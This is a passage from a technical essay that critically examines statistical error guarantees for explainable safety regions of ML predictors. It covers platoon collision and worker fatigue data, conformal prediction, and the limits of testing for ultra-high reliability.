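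Each interval of an "or" region must be free of collisions by itself. If one run with a packet error rate of 0.22 and very hard braking ends in a collision, the search has to keep the packet error limit below 0.22. In an "and" region, the limit on braking already excludes that run, so the search doesn't have to lower the packet error limit.

The published thresholds allow a check that Narteni and colleagues don't make. The Inside method started with a packet error rate of at most 0.33 and a braking force below 3,500 N. Joining these two intervals with "and" gives a rectangle that lies within the Outside region, so it contains no collisions even before tuning. If the runs are spread evenly over the Outside region, the rectangle holds about 45% of them, for a TNR of about 0.15. Replacing "or" with "and" would then have given the Inside method a slightly higher TNR than its tuning did (0.13).

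If the search could also have widened the rectangle, it could have reached the Outside region. So the logical form could account for the whole difference on the platoon data.

An "and" region isn't always the larger one. If collisions happened only when hard braking coincided with a poor wireless link, they would all lie in one corner of the plot, and an L-shaped "or" region would fit around them well. The platoon collisions are more scattered because they also depend on speed, gap and the number of vehicles, which neither region uses.

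The zero-error rules are further evidence that starting from the safe class is not the problem. They also start from that class, but they join the conditions within each rule with "and", and their TNR after tuning was higher than the Outside method's on both datasets. The comparison is imperfect because the zero-error rules also use more features and still missed a few collisions on the platoon data.

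### Different features on the fatigue data

The features also differ on the fatigue data. Both methods used back position, but Outside combined it with the variation in wrist jerk and Inside combined it with mean chest acceleration. Narteni and colleagues use this to explain the difference in TNR. In their plots, fatigued and non-fatigued readings are harder to separate by back position and chest acceleration than by back position and wrist jerk.

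The feature rankings support this explanation. The Logic Learning Machine and a decision tree both ranked back position and variation in wrist jerk as the two most important features. LIME, a technique for explaining individual predictions, ranked the same two highest when applied to a third model. The Outside method could use both features, while the Inside method could use only one.

The logical form probably matters here too. In the Outside region, the back position can be as high as 0.42 if the variation in wrist jerk is low. In the Inside region, the back position has to be sufficient by itself, and its limit is −1.68, 2.1 standard deviations lower. (The thesis omits the minus sign and says the Outside threshold is the lower of the two.) The chest condition can't add much, because it applies only to readings more than 3.6 standard deviations above the average.

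### How to separate the causes

An experiment could separate these causes by varying them one at a time. On the platoon data, this would take four searches, one for each combination of starting class and logical form. All four would use the same two features and grid and maximize the TNR directly. The intervals for the two classes face each other along the same axes, so the starting class should make no difference if the grid covers the full range. If it did make a difference, the cause would be a restriction on the search.

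On the fatigue data, the experiment would also have to try both logical forms on both pairs of features. It would then need to be repeated on many random splits of the data, with all of a person's readings on the same side of each split. Otherwise the search could tune its thresholds on the same people it is later tested on. Narteni and colleagues suggest cross-validation as future work, but their published results come from a single split, where a few readings could change the ranking of the methods.

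### Why a third feature made the region smaller

In the platoon experiments, the TNR fell from 0.34 to 0.19 when Narteni and colleagues gave the Outside method a third interval, "more than 6 vehicles". They describe this result as surprising. The new region requires a packet error rate below 0.351, a braking force below 6,255 N and at most 5 vehicles.

Adding features shouldn't make the best region worse. The simulated platoons have at most 8 vehicles, so "more than 8 vehicles" covers no runs. If the search raised the threshold from 6 to 8, the third condition would exclude nothing, and the two-feature region, with its TNR of 0.34, would be available again. Narteni's algorithm allows this because its limits let a threshold move anywhere within the range of the data.

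The volume objective doesn't explain the result either. The two-feature region fills about 35% of the feature space and the three-feature region about 18%, so a search for the largest volume would also have ranked the two-feature region higher.

A restriction on the search is a more likely cause. The publications describe the Outside method as expanding the unsafe intervals, and all five thresholds in its two platoon regions moved in that direction. If the search could only expand the intervals, the vehicle threshold couldn't rise above 6, and the region had to exclude every platoon of 7 or 8 vehicles. Even with that restriction, a better region than the published one was possible. If all six platoon sizes are equally common, excluding two of them reduces the TNR from 0.34 to about 0.23, which is still higher than the published region's 0.19.

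The numbers do fit if the search also had to move every threshold by at least one step. Between the two searches, δ changes by 0.15 for the packet error rate and by 0.25 for braking, which suggests that both used a grid with steps of 0.05. One step lowers the vehicle threshold from 6 to 5.7 and so excludes platoons of six as well. Only half of the two-feature region would then remain, giving a TNR of about 0.17, which is below 0.19. This is a guess based on the published values, but Narteni and colleagues have released their code, so someone could test it.

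### Joining the two regions

Joining the Outside and Inside platoon regions keeps the FNR at zero on the same runs, because neither region contains a collision. Narteni and colleagues plot the joined region but don't report its TNR. It must be at least 0.34, the TNR of the Outside region. Adding the Inside region's 0.13 gives a maximum of 0.47, which is possible only if the regions share no safe runs. The regions overlap, since a platoon with few packet errors and light braking belongs to both. If the runs are spread evenly, the joined TNR is about 0.4. On the fatigue data, the same reasoning gives a TNR between 0.20 and 0.26.

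On new runs, the joined region would miss every collision that either region misses, so its FNR could be as high as the sum of the two regions' FNRs.

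## What error guarantee a safety region carries

An FNR of zero in one set of runs doesn't by itself limit how many collisions will fall inside the region in the next. In 2021, Narteni and colleagues cautiously described their aim as regions where false negatives "tend to zero". In the 2022 article on platoons, Narteni and colleagues wrote of regions "with statistical zero error", which sounds more like a guarantee.

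Carlevaro and Mongelli explain in *A New SVDD Approach to Reliable and Explainable AI* that "statistical" means the zero error was measured on the available data, not proved in formal logic. How reliable that measurement is depends on how many unsafe cases the data contained and whether those cases had already been used to shape the region.

### The rule of three

If a region has a true FNR of p, each new collision has a chance p of falling inside it. The chance that n independent collisions all fall outside is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. If the true FNR were above 3/n, an observed FNR of zero would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the FNR, and call this shortcut the rule of three.

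The platoon test set had about 110 collisions. If none of them fell inside a region fixed beforehand, the bound on the FNR would be 3/110, or 2.7%. A region that lets through one collision in 40 could still produce that result.

The same rule can bound the share of safe verdicts that are wrong. The Outside region held about 445 of the roughly 1,310 collision-free test runs (34%) and no collisions, so the bound is 3/445, or 0.7%. This bound applies only if collisions are as common in use as in the simulation, whereas the bound on the FNR doesn't depend on how common they are.

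The 48 fatigued test readings in the fatigue data came from only 15 people, and readings from the same person are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a bound of about 6%. If each person's readings were nearly identical, the effective sample would be 15 and the bound about 18%. Even 18% would be too optimistic for new workers if the same people also supplied the training data.

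### Which runs set the thresholds?

All of these bounds require a region fixed before the test. Narteni's algorithm doesn't meet this condition, because it trains the classifier on a dataset T and then chooses the thresholds by counting unsafe points in the same T. The thesis describes no held-out set for the Inside and Outside experiments, so it is unclear whether the published zeros come from T or from separate test runs.

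The 2021 study set aside 30% of the platoon runs for testing. If the search used only the other 70%, it would be somewhat surprising to find no test collisions inside the chosen region. Two collisions, one at each threshold, keep the best two-threshold region for all the data from being larger. If either had been in the test set, the search would have chosen a larger region with a test collision inside. Both must therefore be in the training set for the count to be zero, and the chance of that is about 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. For three thresholds it is about 34%.

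Narteni and colleagues report an FNR of zero for all five of their Inside and Outside regions. Five such results would have a probability of about 2% if the searches were independent, but several use the same data, and a coarse grid leaves some margin around each region. Still, the more likely explanation is that the search tuned the thresholds on the data that produced the zeros. Rerunning the released code with a fresh split would settle whether it did.

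None of the "rules with zero error" covered an unsafe training case, but on the platoon test runs the four joined rules missed 5% of the collisions, or five or six of them. Applying the rule of three to the roughly 265 collisions in the training set would have given an upper bound of 1.1% on the miss rate. On the fatigue data, the FNR rose from zero in training to 6% in testing.

No such check is possible for the tuned rates of 0.02 and 0, because there was no third set of runs.

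### The price of tuning two thresholds

A zero on the tuning data still has some value, because a search over only two thresholds has limited room to fit chance patterns in the data, and the necessary increase in the bound can be calculated. The calculations below assume that the collisions are independent, that other data determined the features and the direction of each threshold, and that the limits of each feature were fixed in advance.

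The Inside region is the easier case because its conditions are joined by "or". It includes a run if the packet error rate is at most a or the braking force is below b. Each condition has to exclude every collision by itself, so the best a lies just below the lowest packet error rate of any collision, and the best b is the lowest braking force of any collision. With one-sided intervals, the Inside method can therefore find each threshold separately instead of trying thousands of combinations.

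Scenario theory, a branch of optimization that deals with randomly sampled constraints, covers this kind of problem. It requires the constraints to be convex, and these are, because each collision simply puts a ceiling on each threshold. With m collisions and k thresholds, the chance that the FNR exceeds ε is at most

∑ C(m, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(m − i), summed from i = 0 to k − 1,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from m. For k = 1, this is the formula behind the rule of three. For k = 2 and 110 collisions, setting it to 0.05 gives ε = 4.2%.

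The Outside region joins its conditions by "and", so it can exclude a collision with either threshold. The permitted pairs of thresholds no longer form a convex set, and this scenario bound doesn't apply. A sample-compression argument does. The final region depends on just two collisions, the ones that block its two thresholds, and anyone who knew those two could reconstruct it. For any given pair, the other m − 2 collisions act as a fresh test. A region with an FNR above ε passes that test with a chance of at most (1 − ε)^(m − 2). There are m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the chance that the search returns such a region is at most

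[m(m − 1)/2] · (1 − ε)^(m − 2).

With 110 collisions there are 5,995 pairs, and the bound is about 10%. Counting candidate regions instead of pairs gives nearly the same bound. If the grid has 10,000 settings and was fixed in advance, replacing the number of pairs with 10,000 and the exponent with m gives 10.5%.

The thesis's drawing of the Outside method shows something else, a closed box around all the unsafe points. Learning theory has a classic result for the tightest such box. In two dimensions, imagine a strip along each of the four sides that contains the outermost ε/4 of the unsafe cases. If the sample has at least one case in every strip, the box reaches into all four and misses at most ε in total. The chance that a particular strip is empty is (1 − ε/4)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm/4). Adding the chances for four strips and requiring the sum to be at most δ gives m ≥ (4/ε) · ln(4/δ).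 For d features, the formula is

m ≥ (2d/ε) · ln(2d/δ).

With d = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,750 unsafe cases. The constraints for the tightest box are convex, so scenario theory with k = 4 gives a bound of far fewer cases for the same box.

| Region and type of bound | 95% bound on the FNR with 110 collisions | Collisions needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Any region fixed before the test | 2.7% | 299 |
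| Two tuned thresholds joined by "or", scenario bound | 4.2% | 473 |
| Tightest box in two dimensions, scenario bound | 6.9% | 773 |
| Two tuned thresholds joined by "and", compression bound | 10% | about 1,710 |
| Tightest box in two dimensions, classic bound | 16% | about 1,750 |

These are upper bounds, so the Outside region isn't necessarily worse than the Inside region, and its true FNR may be far below 10%. But its logical form, which probably gave it the higher TNR, also makes its observed FNR of zero harder to interpret. If the same data also determined the features and directions, the bound would be higher. Five features make ten pairs, each with four combinations of directions, and allowing for these 40 options would raise the bound from 10% to about 13%.

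For a simulated platoon, it is much easier to get a good bound by freezing the region and running the simulator again. At a collision rate of 8%, collecting 299 new collisions would take about 3,740 runs, fewer than the original dataset contained. If none fell inside the region, the FNR bound would be 1%, with no need for theory about tuning. If one did, the same bound would require 473 collisions, or about 5,900 runs. Fatigue data are harder to collect because each new person must do three hours of simulated warehouse work.

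### Split conformal prediction

After the threshold searches, Narteni turned to conformal prediction, partly because the searches lack a formal basis for the error they reach. In conformal prediction, the user first chooses an acceptable error rate ε. The method then gives each case a set of labels, which may contain one label, both or neither. An error means that the true label is missing from the set.

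In the "split" version, the user trains the classifier on one part of the data and keeps another part as a calibration set. A score function gives higher scores to labels that fit a case worse. The method scores the true label of each of the n calibration cases, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold. A new case's set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

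For example, suppose nine calibration runs have true-label scores of

0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.30, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.81.

With ε = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.55. Three new platoons might then get the following sets:

| Platoon | Score for "no collision" | Score for "collision" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | No collision |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | Both |
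| C | 0.70 | 0.85 | Empty |

If the new run comes from the same source as the nine calibration runs, its true-label score is equally likely to occupy any of the ten places in the combined order. Eight of those places are at or below the eighth calibration score, so the set is guaranteed to contain the true label with 80% probability, whatever the classifier and however poor the score function.

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. This condition is slightly weaker than independence, but a new vehicle or a different road can still violate it. The calibration set also has to be large enough. With nine runs and ε = 0.05, the threshold would be at position 10, but there are only nine scores, so every set would have to contain both labels. A 5% error rate needs at least 19 calibration cases, and a 1% rate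 needs at least 99.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set can give a threshold with a higher error rate, which persists until someone recalibrates. Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues discuss a stricter requirement in *CONFIDERAI*, that the error rate stay below a limit E with probability at least 1 − δ. They note that E should be larger than ε but set the two equal to simplify the calculation. With ordinary conformal calibration, the error rate would then exceed the limit for roughly half of all calibration sets. The excess is tiny with 10,000 calibration cases but not with 100.

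### The CONFIDERAI score

CONFIDERAI is a score function designed for rule-based models. Its premise is that a label fits a case well if the case lies deep inside the boxes of good rules for that label. Narteni's thesis gives a revised version, which works as follows:

1. For each rule that covers the case and predicts the label, measure the distance from the case to every side of the rule's box.
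2. Add up the inverses of these distances. The sum, γ, is large if the case is near an edge.
3. Adjust γ for the rule's overlap with other rules.
4. Convert the result to τ = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)).
5. Multiply τ by 1 − R, where R is the rule's relevance.
6. Multiply the results for all the rules from step 1.

Carlevaro and colleagues illustrate the distances with two points in a box of 22 by 10 units. One point is 8 and 14 units from the left and right sides and 4 and 6 units from the other two, so γ = 1/8 + 1/14 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 0.61. The other is closer to a corner and has γ = 0.93. Without an overlap adjustment, the values of τ are 0.65 and 0.72. The scores are then 0.32 and 0.36 if the rule has a relevance of 0.5, and 0.065 and 0.072 if its relevance is 0.9.

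Relevance matters much more than position. Because γ is never negative, τ lies between 0.5 and 1, so position can change a rule's contribution by at most a factor of two. The inverse distances also depend on the units. A margin of 1,000 N in braking force adds 0.001 to γ, while a margin of 0.1 in packet error rate adds 10. Unless the features are rescaled, packet error rate will dominate γ.

The overlap adjustment measures overlap as the volume two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Overlap with rules for the same label should lower the label's score, because it makes the label more plausible, and overlap with rules for the other label should raise it. But the printed formula multiplies γ by the average overlap with same-label rules and divides by the average overlap with opposing rules, so agreement raises the score. The fraction is probably upside down. The average guarantee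 still holds, since it applies to any score function, but the error could make the prediction sets less useful.

### Average error and error inside the region

Narteni tested the revised score with the Logic Learning Machine on ten datasets, using 10,000 calibration cases for each. The platoon data here cover wider ranges than before, and 44% of the 20,000 runs end in a collision. The table shows the results for ε = 5%. The last column, which is not in the thesis but is calculated from its figures, shows the wrong one-label answers. These are the errors minus the empty sets, since an empty set is always wrong and a set with both labels never is.

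| Dataset | Average error | Error, class 0 | Error, class 1 | One-label answers | Wrong among one-label answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden network traffic (peer-to-peer) | 3.9% | 7.9% | 0% | 96.6% | 1% |
| Hidden network traffic (secure shell) | 3.9% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 76.1% | 4% |
| Smoking, from body measurements | 5.1% | 6.8% | 2.1% | 35.4% | 14% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 4.9% | 5.7% | 4.2% | 23.9% | 20% |
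| Vehicle platooning | 5.2% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 76.0% | 6% |
| Jet engine faults | 5.8% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 55.7% | 9% |
| Eyes open or closed, from brain signals | 6.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 48.7% | 12% |
| Smart-home network attacks | 4.0% | 0.9% | 7.0% | 82.6% | 4% |
| Gamma-ray telescope | 6.6% | 3.7% | 11.6% | 61.5% | 10% |
| Fire alarm | 1.1% | 0% | 2.2% | 98.5% | 1% |

The average error is near or below 5% in most rows, as it should be, but for cardiovascular disease one in five definite answers is wrong. The method answers "both" for 76% of the patients, and that answer can't be an error, so nearly all the allowed errors fall on the remaining patients. A safety region consists of definite answers, so a doctor who took 5% as the error rate inside the region would underestimate it by a factor of four.

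On the telescope data, the average error is above the chosen rate at all four levels that Narteni tried, for example 2.5% instead of 1% and 13% instead of 10%. With 10,000 calibration cases, random variation in the calibration sample should change the error by well under one percentage point, so either the test set was very small or the calibration and test data were not exchangeable. Narteni nevertheless concludes from the results that the prediction sets are valid on every dataset.

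The problem with definite answers is extreme in the earlier version of the score, which Carlevaro and colleagues published as a preprint in 2023. On the platoon data with ε = 5%, the average error was 5.0%, as guaranteed. But 94.6% of the sets contained both labels, 5.4% contained one and practically none were empty. A set with both labels cannot be wrong, so the errors must have been among the one-label sets, more than 90% of which were wrong. On the smart-home data, errors and one-label sets each made up 5.0% of cases, so essentially every definite answer was wrong.

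The earlier version probably produces so many two-label sets because it adds the rules' contributions instead of multiplying them. Suppose one rule for a label contributes 0.32. A second such rule raises the sum to 0.64, so the added support makes the label look less plausible. With multiplication, the score falls to about 0.10. Carlevaro and colleagues attribute the two-label sets to the underlying classifiers, which they say need improvement. But the revised score gives one-label answers for 76% of the platoon runs, and most of those answers are correct. The average guarantee held for both versions, so checking it would not have shown that the first was unusable.

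Narteni also compared the revised score with the usual one for classifiers, which is 1 minus the predicted probability of the label. The two produced similar shares of one-label answers. On this evidence, the geometry of the boxes adds little to the classifier's probabilities.

### Conformal critical sets

Narteni turns prediction sets into a region by defining the conformal critical set, which consists of all cases whose prediction set contains only the target class. If the target is "no collision", this set is a safety region. The platoon experiment instead used "collision" as the target, so the goal was to find conditions where a collision is nearly certain. Such a region limits false alarms but gives no direct evidence about missed collisions.

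The set has no simple description in terms of thresholds. Narteni therefore relabels the calibration cases by whether they belong to it and retrains the Logic Learning Machine on the new labels. This produces ordinary rules that people can read. On the platoon data with ε = 5%, these rules found 72% of the collisions, and 86% of the runs they labelled as collisions were collisions (their precision). Across the ten datasets, precision ranged from 62% to 98%.

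Conformal prediction's guarantee applies to the original prediction sets. The new rules only approximate the region that those sets define, so the 14% of wrong labels in the platoon case doesn't contradict the guarantee. For the 2023 version, which encloses the critical points with a different classifier, Carlevaro and colleagues likewise write that conformity in the resulting region is "expected but not guaranteed". Anyone who wants to use the readable rules has to test them separately.

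One of Narteni's examples lets us compare a measured error of zero with the true error. The data come from two normal distributions, with means of 2 and 0 on the first feature. The original rule for the first class applies above 0.9964 and has an error of 2.3%. After relabelling, the threshold rises to 1.2154 and the error on the test set is 0. The true error can't be zero, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. If the standard deviation is 0.5, which matches the original error of 2.3%, the true error above the new threshold is about 0.75%.

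### Calibrating on the unsafe class

A method can also meet an average guarantee and still have a high FNR. If 8% of runs end in a collision, a method with an average error of 5% could make all its errors on collisions and miss 62.5% (5/8) of them. The ten datasets show milder versions of this. On the telescope dataset, for example, the error was 3.7% in one class and 11.6% in the other.

Class-conditional calibration solves this by using a separate threshold for each class. For the label "collision", it sorts only the scores of calibration runs that ended in a collision. If ε is 5%, the prediction set then contains "collision" for at least 95% of new collisions. The safety region consists of the runs whose set contains only "no collision", so its FNR is at most 5% on average over calibration sets. This bound holds regardless of how many collision-free runs the data contain.

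With 110 calibration collisions, the threshold is the 106th-lowest score (111 × 0.95, rounded up), so up to four collisions can score above it and fall inside the safety region. For 95% confidence that the FNR is below 5% with this particular calibration set, the region may contain at most one. If two were allowed, a region with a true FNR of 5% would meet the limit about 8% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

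Even then, the share of safe verdicts that are wrong depends on how common collisions are. With an FNR of 5% and a TNR of 34%, about 1.3% of safe verdicts are wrong if 8% of runs end in a collision. If 44% do, as in the full platoon dataset, about 10% are wrong. A certifier who wants to limit wrong verdicts can freeze the region, collect new cases that fall inside it under realistic conditions, and count the collisions among them.

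Carlevaro and colleagues mention earlier work that calibrated each rule separately, a variant called Mondrian conformal prediction. This controls the average error among the cases that each rule covers, so a low error rate for one rule can't offset a high rate for another. It needs enough calibration cases for every rule, and it doesn't control the FNR unless it also calibrates each class separately.

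### Regions with one adjustable setting

The tuning penalty disappears if a single setting controls the region's size and the region only gains points as the setting increases. Each unsafe case then has a value at which it enters the region. If the user stops just before the first of m unsafe cases enters, the chance that the FNR exceeds ε is (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is the rule of three again, even though the m cases determined the setting. A bound of 1% requires 299 unsafe cases, compared with about 1,710 for two thresholds joined by "and". The region's shape still has to come from other data.

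Probabilistic safety regions use this idea. The user can also allow a few unsafe calibration cases inside the region to make it larger, but this requires more data. For a bound of 1% with 95% confidence, the user needs 473 unsafe cases in total if one is allowed inside, and 773 if three are. Carlevaro and colleagues use a simple formula, 7.47/ε times ln(1/δ), which gives about 2,240 calibration cases for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The formula is easier to apply than the exact calculation, but it requires more cases than necessary if only a few errors are permitted.

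A sphere is a natural candidate for such a region because one setting, the radius, controls its size. Support vector data description (SVDD), the method that Carlevaro and Mongelli adapt, finds the smallest sphere that contains most of the points of one class. It minimizes R² + C∑ξᵢ, where R is the radius, ξᵢ measures how far point i lies outside, and C sets the penalty for leaving points out. A transformation of the features, called a kernel, lets the sphere correspond to an irregular shape in the original space. That shape can follow a diagonal or curved boundary that would take many boxes, arranged in steps, to approximate.

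Carlevaro and Mongelli give two ways to remove wrong-class points from the sphere. One shrinks the radius in small steps, and the other repeatedly fits a new sphere to the points inside the old one until few enough wrong points remain. Only the first keeps a single setting. Both stop when the error on the test set falls below a chosen limit, so the test set is used for tuning. But for their later comparisons they use a separate validation set, which the platoon study lacked.

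Two methods, shrinking the region's radius and fitting the region repeatedly, were tested on 5,000 samples of network traffic, some of which contained hidden communication. The region was meant to enclose hidden traffic and exclude legitimate traffic. Shrinking the radius left 1.08% of the legitimate samples inside, and repeated fitting left 0.79%. Despite its name, the repeated-fitting algorithm, "ZeroFPRSVDD", stops at a small error rate that need not be zero.

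They also report that 84.71% of the points in the second region are "safe", which they define as the share of points inside that belong to the target class. By this definition, about 15% of the points in the region would be legitimate traffic, even though less than 1% of all legitimate traffic lies inside. The definition may be a mistake, because the article elsewhere uses the percentage to measure the region's size. If the definition is correct, these two error rates differ by a factor of almost 20.

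A curved region is harder to read than a few thresholds, so Carlevaro and Mongelli generate new points near its boundary, classify them with the sphere, and train the Logic Learning Machine to imitate the result. In a study of robot navigation, Narteni similarly derives rules from probabilistic and conformal regions with ε = 10%, using a technique called anchors, which finds short rules that describe how the model behaves around individual cases. Narteni tests these rules against both the region's labels and what the robots did. Only the second comparison can show whether the rules are safe, because a rule can reproduce the region's labels accurately, including its mistakes.

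## The case for judging a predictor by its behaviour

The rule of three gives the same bound for a predictor with two readable thresholds as for a neural network with a million weights, because behavioural assessment needs only the inputs, the model's verdicts and the true outcomes.

### What a test measures

A test measures what people care about, in this case whether platoons that the model declares safe go on to crash. Narteni and colleagues ran their platoon classifier on test cases and found that it missed 24.6% of collisions. Nobody could have worked out that figure from the rules alone, because it also depends on how vehicles brake and how often each situation arises.

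Testing also lets an assessor compare different kinds of model directly. The assessor can give the same runs to a rule set, a decision tree and a neural network, then compare their FNRs and TNRs. If the network misses fewer collisions at the same TNR, the assessor has a reason to prefer it even though nobody can read it.

A test of the complete system can catch faults outside the model. Suppose a rule predicts no collision for speeds up to 57 km/h, and a mechanic fits a speed sensor that reports miles per hour. A platoon travelling at 88 km/h then produces a reading of 55, so the rule still predicts no collision. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the rule, and testing the model on stored correct readings would also miss the fault, but a road test would soon expose it. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes safety as a property of the whole system, since accidents often happen when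 components that each work as specified interact in unexpected ways.

Finally, an assessor can judge a predictor's behaviour without understanding the model. This matters even for rule-based predictors, because larger sets of rules are harder to read. In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that a system of 200 logical rules may be fairly transparent but asks whether one with 100,000 would be. An assessor can count missed collisions just as easily for either system.

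### Accepting what works before knowing why

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabilizer without a settled account of why it works. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so London argues that a well-run trial can be better evidence than a plausible explanation. On this view, insisting on an explainable diagnostic model could deprive patients of a more accurate one.

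The analogy is good for common outcomes and weaker for rare ones. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies of a side effect, the true death rate could still be one in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for a drug that saves many more lives, but it would be far too high for an aircraft's flight controls.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a more general defence, which they call computational reliabilism. They start from "epistemic opacity", a person's inability to access and check every step that justifies a result. Computer simulations take far too many steps for anyone to check, so if trust required checking them all, nobody could justifiably believe a simulation.

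Their answer adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, whereas an unreliable machine may have produced a good cup by luck. Durán and Formanek apply this to simulations, but add that researchers must be able to give reasons for considering the process reliable. They discuss four sources of such reasons:

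- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its mathematical model correctly and that the results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself

They expect the argument to extend to other uses of computers if suitable grounds exist. For the platoon predictor, the grounds have to cover the simulator as well as the rules, because the simulator supplied the "true" outcomes. A low FNR on simulated runs shows that the rules agree with the simulator. Validation would require braking tests with real vehicles, and robustness analysis would require running the same platoons in a simulator built on different assumptions.

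Computational reliabilism doesn't fully support judging a predictor by its behaviour alone. Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation among the stronger sources for attributing reliability, and verification includes checking that the programmers implemented the algorithms correctly, which usually means looking at the code.

A tendency to be right is also too weak a standard for safety, because a predictor can be right most of the time and still miss every collision. Anyone arguing from behaviour that a predictor is safe has to state which error matters and how rare it must be. For some systems, the required rate is so low that testing can't confirm it.

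### The billion-hour problem

In civil aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than about once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that this limit comes from the requirement that no such failure should happen in the entire life of an aircraft type, about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights averaging 90 minutes each.

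The requirement is less excessive than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, and each system adds risk.

The rule of three also applies to hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, testers have to run it for about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

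Settling for even odds doesn't help much. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the rule that after n hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n failure-free hours is about 50%. The rule follows from treating all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, which makes the chance of surviving m more hours n/(n + m), or one half when m = n. Even odds of surviving the next billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years.

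Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years. One failure is weak evidence of the rate, so they also calculate how long it would take to distinguish this system from one ten times worse. That test ends at the third failure, after an expected 342 years.

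Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault they found. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for another program and estimated that finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years.

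The problem is milder for automated cars. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. That distance is 3 divided by the fatality rate of American drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the same figures. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 mph would need more than ten years to cover the distance. A large commercial fleet could cover it much faster, but it would be carrying passengers before the evidence was complete, and a major software update could make the earlier miles less relevant.

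The objection applies only to extremely low rates. For the platoon, a simulator can easily supply enough collisions to support a claimed FNR below 1%. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them.

### Faster tests and better-aimed ones

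One reply is to run tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli show that the time this saves depends on how often a system receives an input. If each input takes 0.1 seconds to test, a system that receives ten inputs per second would need 1.14 million years of testing to reach an expected first failure under their requirement, while one that receives a single input per day would need 1.3 years. A predictor that a platoon consults only when the leader brakes is therefore much easier to test than one that runs continuously. Butler and Finelli warn, however, that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that checking whether an answer is correct also takes time.

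Computers have become far faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation has made very long tests feasible. But they say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether one can trust the test harness, which runs the tests, and the oracle, which decides whether each answer is correct. If there is a 1% chance that a simulator misrepresents hard braking, a billion simulated runs without a failure do not reduce that chance.

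Another reply is to test rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Suppose hard braking with a very poor wireless link makes up one in 10,000 real braking events. A tester simulates 1,000 of these events, and the predictor misses 20 collisions. This 2% miss rate adds 0.02/10,000, or two misses per million braking events, to the overall rate. Finding 20 such misses by random sampling would take about ten million runs.

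This is a simple form of importance sampling. The correction depends on the assumed frequency being accurate. If the tester assumes that the dangerous situation makes up one in 10,000 events and it really makes up one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The tester also has to know which situations to test. The rules of a rule-based predictor can help here, because they reveal thresholds and gaps that deserve extra tests. The assessment then uses structural evidence to choose the tests and behavioural evidence to judge the results.

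### Starting with some confidence

An assessor can also reduce the testing needed by using what they already know. In Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But few people can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's details.

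Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the 275 million miles. They suppose that a company aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, so the target is ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. The claim to be tested is more modest, that the rate is at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the human rate. Let θ be the prior confidence that the car meets the target. In the worst case, the car's rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or just above p, where a bad car is hardest to detect. After n miles without a fatality, the odds that the claim is true are at least

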